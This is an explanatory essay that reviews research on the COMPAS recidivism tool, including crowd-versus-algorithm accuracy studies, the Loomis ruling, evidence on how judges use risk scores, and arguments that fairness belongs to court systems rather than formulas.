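Julia Dressel, then a computer science student at Dartmouth College, noticed that both sides of the ProPublica dispute assumed that an algorithm predicts better than people do. She told Route Fifty that she could not find any research proving it (*A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People*, 2018). Dressel and her professor, Hany Farid, tested the assumption in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They found that people recruited online, voting in groups of 20, were as accurate as COMPAS at predicting rearrest, and so was a formula that used only age and prior convictions.

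### Strangers judge 1,000 defendants

Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from ProPublica's two-year file and wrote a short description of each. Each description gave the person's age and sex, the charge, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour, and the numbers of adult prior offences, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours. They recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for online tasks. Each participant read 50 descriptions and predicted whether each person would commit another crime within two years. After every answer, participants learned whether they were right and their average accuracy so far. They earned $1, plus a $5 bonus if they got more than 65 percent right. A second group saw the same descriptions with the defendant's race added.

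Individuals were right 62 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time on the same defendants. Bansak (2018) reanalysed the individuals' answers in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* and found that the worst participants got 38 percent right and the best 80 percent. Since 48 percent of the defendants reoffended, someone who answered "no" every time would have been right 52 percent of the time.

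Twenty people judged each defendant, so Dressel and Farid could also take a majority vote. Voting cancels out some individual mistakes, and it raised accuracy to 67 percent, too close to COMPAS for the difference to be statistically significant. The racial pattern of errors was similar too:

| | Vote, race not shown | Vote, race shown | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 67.0% | 66.5% | 65.2% |
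| False positive rate, Black defendants | 37% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 29% | 30% | 31% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 40% | 42% | 48% |

Participants who did not know a defendant's race still wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Dressel's explanation, in Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, is that prior convictions can stand in for race. Chouldechova's formula also applies to human guesses and makes a gap in this direction likely. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that replacing COMPAS with people would remove the gap ProPublica found.

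The vote and COMPAS were about equally accurate, but they made the same prediction for only 69.2 percent of the defendants, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). That figure and the two accuracy rates imply that when they agreed, they were right about 73 percent of the time. When they disagreed, the vote was right 53 percent of the time and COMPAS 47 percent, both close to chance. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, looked for the characteristics of defendants that led to these disagreements.

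### A formula with two inputs

Dressel and Farid also fitted logistic regressions to the Broward data. A model using the seven facts the participants had seen was right 66.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.4 percent for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*. A model using only age and the total number of prior convictions did about equally well, at 67 percent, and its errors showed the same racial pattern. Barenstein found that correcting the file barely changes overall accuracy, so the correction hardly affects these comparisons.

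Dressel and Farid contrasted the two inputs in their formula, age and criminal record, with the "137 features" of COMPAS. Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, called this highly misleading because the risk assessment uses only six inputs. The company is right, and the mistake exaggerated the contrast. But in Broward County, the additional inputs did not make COMPAS measurably more accurate than the two-input formula.

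The company also suspected overfitting, which happens when a formula fits accidental patterns in the data used to build it and so looks more accurate than it would on new people. A later study ruled this out by training a similar model on the 6,214 other defendants in the file and testing it on Dressel and Farid's 1,000, where it was right 68 percent of the time. The simple models may still have had an advantage, because they were trained on Broward defendants and COMPAS was not.

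According to equivant, the findings reflected well on COMPAS, because pooling many people's guesses is known to be a strong method of prediction and matching it is an achievement. This is a fair response to the comparison with pooled guesses, but it does not address the comparison with a formula simple enough to work out by hand.

### Did the design help the participants?

Researchers had compared statistical tools with human judgment for decades before 2018, and the tools had usually been more accurate. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, complained that the study ignored nearly all of this work. Two of them, Lowenkamp and Flores, had also defended COMPAS against ProPublica in 2016.

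Their main objection was that the design gave laypeople two advantages. The descriptions contained almost nothing except known predictors of reoffending, whereas a judge also reads about jobs, family, health, the victim's losses and much else that may be irrelevant or prejudicial. The participants were also trained by the feedback they received after each answer, while judges rarely learn what became of the people they released.

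Holsinger and colleagues also doubted that the participants were laypeople. The task was advertised as "Predicting Crime", which might have attracted people with relevant training, and the $5 bonus might have led some to look up the predictors of recidivism online. These are guesses, and a score of 62 percent does not suggest much expertise. They more convincingly pointed out that COMPAS beat the typical individual by a statistically significant margin, which Dressel and Farid had played down by calling COMPAS "just barely" better.

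A court may want a probability rather than a yes or no, and the obvious way to get one from a crowd is to take the share who answered yes. Bansak found that these shares were poorly calibrated and too often close to 0 or 100 percent. Two statistical models fitted to the same seven facts gave more reliable probabilities.

Part of that overconfidence probably comes from asking a yes-or-no question. If 20 people each think a defendant has a 60 percent chance of reoffending, all 20 will answer yes, and the share answering yes will be 100 percent. Bansak compared the crowd with newly fitted models, so the result does not show that COMPAS gives better probabilities than people do.

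### What changes when the task gets harder

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, directly tested the objections about feedback and information. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants chose a probability from a 30-point scale instead of answering yes or no, and they earned larger bonuses for more accurate probabilities. A computer randomly decided who would get feedback.

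The first experiment used Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants. The second used the same defendants, but participants predicted arrests for violent crime, which are much rarer.

| Correct predictions | Any new arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback (last 10 of 50 answers) | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression by Lin and colleagues | 68% | 89% |
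| Answering "no" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

When participants predicted whether a defendant would have any new arrest, Lin and colleagues got nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid, even without feedback. For violent arrests, participants did far worse than COMPAS because they predicted them too often, although the instructions repeatedly told them that only 11 percent of the defendants had such an arrest. Feedback corrected much of this error, as participants who received it gradually became less likely to predict an arrest.

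Only 11 percent of defendants had a new violent arrest, so answering "no" for everyone would match COMPAS's 89 percent accuracy. This comparison shows that people overestimate rare events, but it is little evidence of how well COMPAS distinguishes dangerous defendants from harmless ones.

The other two experiments are more informative about that. Participants judged people who had been scored with a rival tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), in two other states. Some participants saw only age, sex and number of past arrests. Others saw a fuller description covering ten risk factors, such as employment, friends and drinking. The extra information hardly changed how well participants ranked the defendants by risk, but it improved the ranking by Lin and colleagues' model. In one state, 9 percent of the people on probation went back to prison or jail. The half rated riskiest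 by participants with the fuller descriptions contained 58 percent of those who went back, compared with 50 percent for a random half. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R contained 74 percent, and the riskiest half according to Lin and colleagues' model contained 80 percent.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Dressel and Farid's 67 percent is the accuracy of a vote among 20 people, while Lin and colleagues measured individuals, who are the better comparison for a judge deciding alone. Dressel and Farid also chose a task that suits people, with few facts, constant feedback and an outcome that happens about half the time. People nearly matched COMPAS when Lin and colleagues kept those conditions, but usually did worse than COMPAS when the conditions changed.

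Their evidence is strongest for the effects of feedback and information, which they assigned at random. They varied the base rate by switching to another outcome or another state, so other differences between the cases might explain part of the effect.

Dressel and Farid replied in Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?* that the feedback substituted for the experience that judges and parole boards have and online participants lack. Farid thought the new study took the feedback "a little too literally". But neither study tested judges, and experience improves people's predictions only if they find out how those predictions turned out, which seldom happens in courts.

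### Working back from the scores to the formula

Age and criminal record may predict recidivism as well as COMPAS does. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* uses the Broward data to investigate how COMPAS itself uses these two factors, without access to its formula.

The method starts by plotting everyone's raw score against their age. Suppose the score is the sum of a part for age and parts for other things, like criminal history, that can raise the score but never take it below some minimum. The lowest scores at each age should then belong to people with nothing else raising their score, so the bottom edge of the plot shows the part due to age alone. For the general score, this edge is a curve that falls by about 0.056 a year until the early thirties, about 0.03 a year until 50, and about 0.02 a year after that.

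This is why the broad age groups in ProPublica's regression can make an effect of age look like an effect of race. By these estimates, a 45-year-old has a raw score about 0.8 lower than an otherwise identical 25-year-old, yet the regression puts both in the same group. Treating the effect of age as linear, as the company's printed formula does, would reduce the error but not remove it, because the score actually falls fastest with age among the young.

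Northpointe's Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied in the same journal. They objected that the printed formula was only an informal description, and pointed out that the analysis had tried removing age but had always kept age at first arrest, which is closely related to it. The second criticism has some force, because the two ages are practically the same for someone with no earlier arrests, so the bottom edge of the plot cannot show how much of the fall in scores is due to each. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and found none. The disagreement makes little difference to the case against ProPublica's regression, since scores fall steeply within the reporters' age groups under either account.

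### Why secrecy might be worse than bias

Rudin and colleagues believe the argument over racial bias has distracted attention from the more basic problem that nobody outside the company and its customers can check a score. A typing error in someone's criminal history can change their score without their knowledge. Officials can use the wrong scale, as Rudin and colleagues say Broward County did when it made pretrial decisions with a score designed for parole. The formula may also be out of date, because the relation between age and crime has changed in many parts of the United States. A judge who cannot see how much a defendant's age counts towards the score has no good way to adjust it for something it leaves out, such as a new drug treatment programme.

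The bias dispute supports their argument. They found the weaknesses in ProPublica's analysis only because the reporters had published their data and code. If Northpointe had done the same in 2016, researchers could have calculated how much of the racial gap came from each input.

A company might defend secrecy if it protected a better product, but Rudin and colleagues see no sign of one. They illustrate the alternative with a rule that a computer found in the Broward data. It predicts an arrest if any of these is true:

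- the person is a man aged 19 or 20
- the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

Jackson and Mendoza objected that the search procedure behind such rules is neither simple nor easy to interpret. Rudin and colleagues replied that only the finished rule has to be simple and easy to interpret. They do not recommend using this rule, but anyone who reads it can see what is wrong with it. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), which Rudin co-wrote, tested a wider range of models on data from Florida and Kentucky. Several transparent models predicted as well as the opaque ones and better than COMPAS, though the results suggested that each place needs its own model.

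According to Rudin and colleagues, Jackson and Mendoza also described COMPAS as logistic regression on a small set of transformed inputs. Logistic regression is a standard method, which makes keeping the model secret harder to justify. By 2020 the company was seeking a patent, which would make the model public, and Rudin and colleagues welcomed this as "a big change".

There is a strong case that keeping COMPAS secret has drawbacks and brings no measurable gain in accuracy. It is less clear that secrecy is worse than bias, because openness would not settle the dispute over fairness. Dressel and Farid's two-variable formula is public, yet its errors differ between Black and white defendants in much the same way as those of COMPAS.

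### How well can anyone predict rearrest?

In Broward County, the majority vote of untrained people, COMPAS and the simple formulas were all right about 65 to 68 percent of the time. Extra data may not help much. When Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, added information about defendants' neighbourhoods to a model for the county, the predictions improved only negligibly, but the racial gap in false positive rates widened substantially.

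Studies of other tools and places have found similar results. *The efficacy of violence prediction*, a meta-analysis of nine risk tools, found that all of them predicted violence moderately and about equally well, and called them "essentially interchangeable" for that purpose. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review from 2022, reports a typical AUC of 0.74 and finds that logistic regression does about as well as more complex methods. Its typical accuracy of 81 percent cannot be compared with the much lower Broward figures, because the studies have different base rates. Answering "no" for everyone was 89 percent accurate only because the base rate was low.

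Recent results are no higher. *Risk Tools Predict Recidivism for Men With Low Intellectual Ability* (2026) studied men with a history of sexual offending. On the Static-99R, a widely used tool, men who reoffended in any way scored on average 0.83 standard deviations higher than men who did not. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.72. For sexual reoffending, the gap was 0.49 standard deviations, or an AUC of about 0.64.

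These studies show a plateau at an AUC of roughly 0.70 to 0.75, but they don't prove that tools can't do better. Most of the tools use similar information, and Lin and colleagues' model ranked people better when it had more of it. Part of the limit comes from the outcome itself, because police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people commit a crime within two years and police arrest 40 of them. Someone who knew exactly who would offend, but not whom the police would catch, would predict 60 arrests and be wrong about 20 people, for an accuracy of 80 percent and an AUC of 0.83. A real tool's accuracy is also limited by what happens after the score, such as losing a job or moving away from old friends.

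Dressel told Scientific American that 65 to 70 percent accuracy is too low for decisions that can keep someone in jail for weeks before trial. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* draws a comparison with psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness, which fell into disrepute in the 1970s and 1980s largely because so many of the people they called dangerous turned out not to be. Most Broward defendants whom COMPAS labelled higher risk for violence also turned out not to be dangerous.

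## The Loomis ruling and what judges do with the scores

In February 2013 police in Wisconsin caught Eric Loomis driving a car used in a drive-by shooting. Prosecutors said he had been driving during the shooting and brought five charges. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which meant the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

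The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales: pretrial, general and violent recidivism. In the same report, the corrections department cautioned that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway as factors in choosing the sentence. Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

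Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Horne refused, saying he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS. The case went to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which ruled against Loomis on 13 July 2016, seven weeks after ProPublica published its article.

### Secrecy, individual treatment and gender

Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, in three ways.

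Loomis first argued that the secrecy of Northpointe's formula violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. He said it put him in the same position as the defendant in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), where the US Supreme Court ruled for a man whose death sentence rested partly on a report his lawyers never saw. The Wisconsin court disagreed, because Loomis and the judge had read the same report. The report listed his scores and 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could correct any wrong answer and argue that the scores were mistaken.

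This deals with errors in the record but not in the calculation, which Rudin and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to check.

Loomis also argued that using COMPAS violated his right to an individualized sentence, because its scores describe how groups behave. The court agreed that this would be a problem if a score decided the sentence. But it thought a judge who weighs the score along with other information has a fuller picture of the defendant. It expected judges to disregard scores that do not fit the defendant, as corrections staff are supposed to do.

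The third argument concerned gender. Because the formula is secret, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS uses gender. Loomis believed that being male counted as a risk factor, while the state said that the software only compares men with other men. The court did not need to decide who was right. Men reoffend more often than women, so the court reasoned that a tool that ignored the difference would be inaccurate for both. The Broward data support this, since women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5.

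However, accuracy might not have been enough if Loomis had brought an equal protection claim. In 1976 the US Supreme Court used equal protection to strike down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, although the state had statistics on young men's drinking and driving.

### What the court allowed

The court let judges consider COMPAS when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, set the terms of probation, or assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

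These rules are hard to reconcile. When the choice is between prison and probation, a judge who finds that a defendant cannot be supervised safely has in effect decided to imprison him. Horne had cited the risk tools in ruling out probation, yet the court found that he had given them "little or no weight". It relied on his other reasons at sentencing and his later statement that the scores made no difference. If courts rely on such statements, few defendants will be able to prove that a score affected their sentence. Paul Zilly, the man in ProPublica's story who had stolen a lawnmower, had better evidence only because his judge said that he would probably have given him a shorter sentence without COMPAS.

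Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. An appeals court would struggle to apply this distinction because it sees only the reasons the judge chose to state.

The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to include these warnings:

- The company has kept the weights and the calculation secret.
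- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- The company designed COMPAS for corrections officials, not for sentencing.

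The warning about race came partly from ProPublica's audit. The court cited the reporters' findings on both kinds of error, noted that Northpointe disputed them, and said it was in no position to judge the research. The court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, which Justice Shirley Abrahamson called a mistake. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," because the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers.

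Freeman argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) that the court failed to protect defendants' right to due process. The warnings' main weakness is that they make judges wary without specifying how much to adjust a score, or in which direction. A judge who reads the warning about race might treat a Black defendant's 8 as a 6. But in Broward County, Black defendants were rearrested at least as often as white defendants with the same label, so this adjustment would make the prediction of rearrest less accurate. It would make sense only if arrests exaggerated Black defendants' offending, or if the judge thought prison did them more harm.

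Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record what they saw as the tool's strengths and weaknesses in each case. That would take more time, but it would show whether a judge had understood the warnings. The warning about the national sample was already going out of date, because the corrections department had announced a switch to Wisconsin norms six months before the ruling. The court did say the warnings should change as new evidence came in.

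In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in force in Wisconsin but did not make it binding on other states. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an account by equivant, the company behind COMPAS, describes the ruling as a unanimous decision that the state can keep using the tool to help judges with sentencing.

Loomis had objected to a judge's use of a risk score, but a later case from Texas raised the worry that judges ignore advice to release defendants. A federal court found that the cash bail system in Harris County violated due process, partly because judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice, and an appeals court upheld the order. According to *Judging Risk*, a law review article on how officials use risk assessment tools, the county's judges had departed from the pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time.

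### Why error rates do not show who was jailed

A higher-risk label does not jail anyone, and ProPublica counted someone as a false positive only after two years at liberty. How many harmless defendants end up in jail depends on what judges do with each label:

share of harmless defendants jailed = (false positive rate × share jailed with a higher-risk label) + ((1 − false positive rate) × share jailed with a low-risk label)

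If Broward's judges jailed everyone with a higher-risk label and nobody else, they would jail 45 percent of the Black defendants who would not reoffend and 23 percent of the white ones, which are ProPublica's false positive rates. If they ignored the score and jailed 30 percent of the people with each label, the share would be 30 percent for both races. If they jailed 70 percent of people with a higher-risk label and 10 percent of the rest, it would be 37 percent for Black defendants and 24 percent for white defendants. Judges might also treat the same label differently depending on race, which could make the gap in jailing larger or smaller than the gap in the scores.

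In *Code is law*, Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024) worked out what would happen if a judge followed the score exactly. They used data on 1,440 Broward defendants, 514 of whom reoffended within two years. The last two columns of this table and the row for a judge who jails nobody follow from their counts.

| Who the judge jails | Jailed but would not reoffend | Released and reoffended | All mistakes | Share of those jailed who would reoffend |
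|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone scoring 4 or more | 577 | 73 | 650 | 43% |
| Anyone scoring 7 or more | 239 | 275 | 514 | 50% |
| Nobody | 0 | 514 | 514 | n/a |

A judge who jailed everyone with a score of 7 or more would make exactly as many mistakes as one who released everyone. Engel and colleagues found that a cutoff of 9 produced the fewest mistakes. They conclude that COMPAS is biased against defendants of every race, because a judge who treats "medium risk" as a reason for jail will detain many more harmless people than she probably realises. They doubt that such predictions meet the federal standard of "clear and convincing evidence" for detaining someone as dangerous.

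The warning to judges is useful, but "bias" is the wrong word for most of what it describes. The mistakes come from the judge's choice of cutoff, and COMPAS does not recommend jailing people at 4 or at 7. Engel and colleagues also describe 4 as medium risk, although the medium band starts at 5, so a judge who went by the labels would make fewer than 577 mistakes. Their best cutoff, 9, is best only if jailing someone who would not reoffend is exactly as bad as releasing someone who does.

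Engel and colleagues accept that this last question is a moral one, and argue mainly that legislators should answer it openly instead of leaving it to a company's software. They built a corrected model that reduced the mistakes to about 478, but its results were nearly the same whatever cutoff the judge chose, so a judge could not be more cautious by choosing a different one. They offer the model only as a demonstration and say that a legislature could have it adjusted to strike a different balance.

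### Broward County before and after COMPAS

In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues studied whether judges in Broward County included confinement in criminal sentences. Engel and colleagues did not observe any judges, and ProPublica had a different decision in mind, pretrial release. Bahl, Topaz and colleagues collected more than ten thousand court records from the county, some from before it adopted COMPAS and some from after. They drew a causal diagram of how judges decide on confinement and used it to compare similar people in the two periods.

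After COMPAS was introduced, people with low scores were much less likely to be confined than similar people had been before, and people with high scores were much more likely. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened.

Using COMPAS could lower the jailing rate for both Black and white defendants and still create a gap between them, as an example with invented jailing rates shows. Suppose judges used to jail half of the defendants in each group. With COMPAS, they jail 60 percent of those labelled higher risk and 30 percent of those labelled low risk, regardless of race. In ProPublica's data, 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants had the higher-risk label. The jailing rate would therefore fall from 50 to 48 percent for Black defendants and from 50 to about 40 percent for white defendants.

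A Black defendant is slightly less likely to be confined than before, which matters more to him than the gap between Black and white defendants does. But most of the benefit has gone to white defendants, and Bahl and colleagues suggest that officials who want to use such scores to reduce the number of prisoners should watch for this imbalance.

The study is the most direct evidence of COMPAS's effects in Broward, but comparing two periods is a weak way to establish a cause. If the county's judges became more lenient for another reason, such as crowded jails, the comparison could make that look like an effect of COMPAS. The diagram helps only if it includes everything important that changed.

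### Kentucky and other places

Judges' responses to risk scores can also fade. Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011, using a different tool from COMPAS. In the following months, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) reported. The rise was larger for people whom the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, as judges were, in Stevenson's words, "going back to their prior ways."

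The number of people in jail changed less than these figures suggest, presumably because many of the people released without bail would otherwise have paid it. An opinion article in The Hill describes the fall in Kentucky's detention rate as small and temporary. It also reports that detention fell dramatically in New Jersey after the state adopted a risk tool, but rose in Lucas County, Ohio. These differences may be partly due to other reforms, but they still support the view of Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who compared Kentucky with Virginia and concluded that a tool's effects depend crucially on how judges use it.

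Judges in Virginia often departed from the sentencing recommendations of the state's tool. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that these departures tended to favour defendants who were married or employed, while Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the recommendation implied.

### When judges overrule the advice

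A randomised trial avoids the problem of comparing different periods. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes one that tested the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that competes with COMPAS. On average, giving judges the score had little effect on their bail decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the trial covered 1,891 cases and that decisions matched the tool's recommendations about 70 percent of the time. Many of those decisions would have been the same without the tool.

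The average effect of a recommendation can be small even when its effect on borderline cases is large. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 50 percent. Albright suggests that judges were more lenient because the recommendation reduced the blame they would take if someone they released was later arrested for violence. But some judges followed the recommendations more than others, and the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores grew. This could happen even if no judge treated the two races differently, for example if the judges who saw mostly white defendants followed lenient advice more often.

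*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it in bail decisions, even though judges may have information that an algorithm lacks. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of this research, the less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. The better judges paid more attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The Wisconsin court counted on judges to disregard scores that don't fit the defendant, but these results suggest that most would be bad at choosing which ones to disregard.

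### An experiment with parole decisions

If judges keep the final say, it might help to show them how a tool could be biased. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 American laypeople, half Black and half white. Participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from ProPublica's file. The researchers had copied each criminal record across both races and both sexes, so that every group had the same base rate, and had added photographs of faces.

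Participants made some decisions alone, some with simulated advice from an AI system, and some with both the advice and a simulated chart of the system's racial bias. The advice was right exactly half the time, so it carried no information.

Accuracy stayed at about 60 percent, but the paper reports that racial gaps shrank when participants had advice and shrank further when they also had the chart. Much of this reduction may be an artifact of the number of decisions, because participants made 8 alone, 16 with advice and 32 with both. With 8 decisions, each person judged only two Black and two white candidates who would not reoffend, so one wrong refusal changed the false positive rate for that race by 50 percentage points. The paper averaged the sizes of participants' gaps regardless of direction, so chance differences did not cancel out. The last column shows the average gap expected if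 everyone decided by tossing a coin.

| | Decisions each | Reported racial gap in false positive rates | Gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 40 points | 38 points |
| With advice | 16 | 20 points | 27 points |
| With advice and chart | 32 | 17 points | 20 points |

The unequal number of decisions could therefore explain most of the apparent improvement. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found that the unequal numbers had no significant effect, but the coin tosses suggest a large one. A better test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition.

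Another of their results does not have this problem. Participants agreed with the unexplained advice 59 percent of the time. They would have matched it only about half the time if they had ignored it, so it swayed them a little even though it was worthless.

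## The argument that the court system, not the score, should be judged

Even a score with equal error rates can lead to unequal jailing, because judges decide what to do with it. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks that calling an algorithm fair or unfair is a category error, because fairness can be a property of a court system but not of a formula on its own.

Narayanan asks whether it would have been just to use COMPAS scores if ProPublica had found no racial gap in the algorithm's errors. He uses this hypothetical to show what the argument over error rates leaves out.

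### Objections that do not depend on a racial gap

Narayanan points to objections that equal error rates would not remove. A court that jails people because of their scores is locking them up for crimes they have not committed, which critics call "precrime". They argue that the state should treat people as responsible agents who can choose to obey the law. Defendants may also be unable to understand or challenge their scores, and heavy use of jail harms the families and neighbours of those jailed. Narayanan takes no side on whether preventive detention is legitimate, but he thinks the fairness debate has drawn attention away from the question.

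The question is much older than COMPAS. When the US Supreme Court upheld preventive detention in 1987, Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, calling the practice "incompatible with the fundamental human rights protected by our Constitution".

The Broward figures allow a rough estimate of how much detention it takes to prevent a violent crime. About 20 percent of the people labeled higher risk for violence were arrested for a new violent crime within two years. If those arrests were spread evenly over the period, the county would have to jail about 120 such people for a month to prevent one violent crime that would have led to an arrest. Police nationally make an arrest in fewer than half of violent crimes, so the number jailed for each crime prevented may be nearer 55.

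Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a month in jail is. The law professors Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending different lengths of time in jail. In the passage Narayanan quotes from their 2022 paper, they conclude that even short stays do grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention. They add that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

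Respondents who have never been in jail may misjudge what it is like, but the survey estimates the harm of being detained, which most studies leave out. The estimate is very high. In the formula that Corbett-Davies and colleagues used to defend a single threshold, it would set the threshold so high that few defendants of any race would reach it.

### Why researchers settled on fairness

Narayanan co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* and describes the roughly five years he spent on it as an exercise in disillusionment. He gives several reasons why unequal error rates became the main complaint. They gave computer scientists a clean mathematical problem and legal scholars new puzzles under existing discrimination law. Newspaper readers immediately recognise unequal treatment as wrong, but the lack of a proper appeal rarely outrages them. Advocates could also present a redistribution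 of benefits and burdens as a technical correction, without first having to win a political argument.

Companies found the complaint about bias easier to accept than demands for deeper change. Narayanan gives the example of companies that sell hiring software and advertise that it has passed bias audits. He knows of no such company that has let outsiders test whether its software predicts job performance.

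This is an insider's interpretation, and Narayanan admits to generalizing broadly. The point about hiring software also applies poorly to COMPAS, because researchers have tested many times whether it predicts rearrest, and it does so moderately well.

### The framing trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues used the phrase "category error" before Narayanan did. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), they applied it to treating fairness as a property of software. They blame a habit that computer science students learn on the first day, treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. They call it the "framing trap" when the box leaves out part of the system that is supposed to be fair.

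In the narrowest analysis, the researcher examines only the model and asks how well it predicts. A broader analysis includes the data, so the researcher can also ask whether the errors differ by race. The broadest also includes the people and institutions that act on the prediction.

ProPublica's and Northpointe's main tables both compare a defendant's risk label with whether the defendant was later arrested, and neither includes the judge's decision. A defendant leaves a bail hearing free, free on bail or in custody, and Selbst and colleagues argue that the fairness of these outcomes is what matters.

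Imagine that a county replaces COMPAS with a tool whose false positive rate is 30 percent for both races. Judges in both of the county's courts jail everyone with a higher-risk label. Judges in the first court release everyone with a low-risk label, but judges in the second jail half of them. A defendant who would not reoffend has a 30 percent chance of going to jail in the first court and a 65 percent chance in the second.

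If 80 percent of harmless white defendants go before the first court and 80 percent of harmless Black defendants go before the second, the county will jail 37 percent of the harmless white defendants and 58 percent of the harmless Black defendants, even though the tool has equal error rates and no judge has treated the races differently. Something similar happened in Kentucky. After the state introduced a risk tool, leniency increased more among judges in mostly white rural counties than among judges in more racially mixed urban areas.

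Field evidence therefore supports this part of the argument well, but not Narayanan's stronger claim that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. If the same two courts used a tool with the false positive rates ProPublica found, 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants, they would jail 67 percent of the harmless Black defendants and 31 percent of the harmless white ones, widening the gap from 21 points to 36. Unequal error rates can therefore make the courts less fair, even though equalizing them would not be enough to make the courts fair.

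Selbst and colleagues also warn that a tool can change what an institution values. They count at least seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A risk score is mainly relevant to one of them, keeping dangerous people off the streets, and judges may come to favour that purpose because they have a number for it. This is plausible, but they present it as a possibility, not a finding about any court.

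### How forecasts carry the past forward

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson 2019) argues that repairing the tool would not remove the racial gap in its forecasts. Mayson compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If police arrested Black people more often than white people in the past, an accurate forecast of arrests will show the same difference in the future. A judge's hunch has the same problem, though it reflects the past less clearly than an algorithm does.

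In 2017 the US arrest rate for Black people was at least twice the rate for white people in every category of crime except drunkenness, drunk driving and liquor law violations. For murder and robbery it was about seven times as high.

Like Hellman, Mayson separates wrong data from accurate data that reflect past injustice, and she argues that the two need different remedies. Marijuana arrests are an example of wrong data, because Black and white people use the drug at about the same rate but police arrest Black people for it much more often. If the data are wrong, she thinks courts should predict something else or make no prediction. Changing a forecast based on accurate data, in her view, only hides a real difference, so courts should change how they respond to risk instead.

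She also argues that risk tools should not predict "any arrest" instead of serious crime just because arrests are easier to count. COMPAS's general score is open to this criticism because it also counts misdemeanours.

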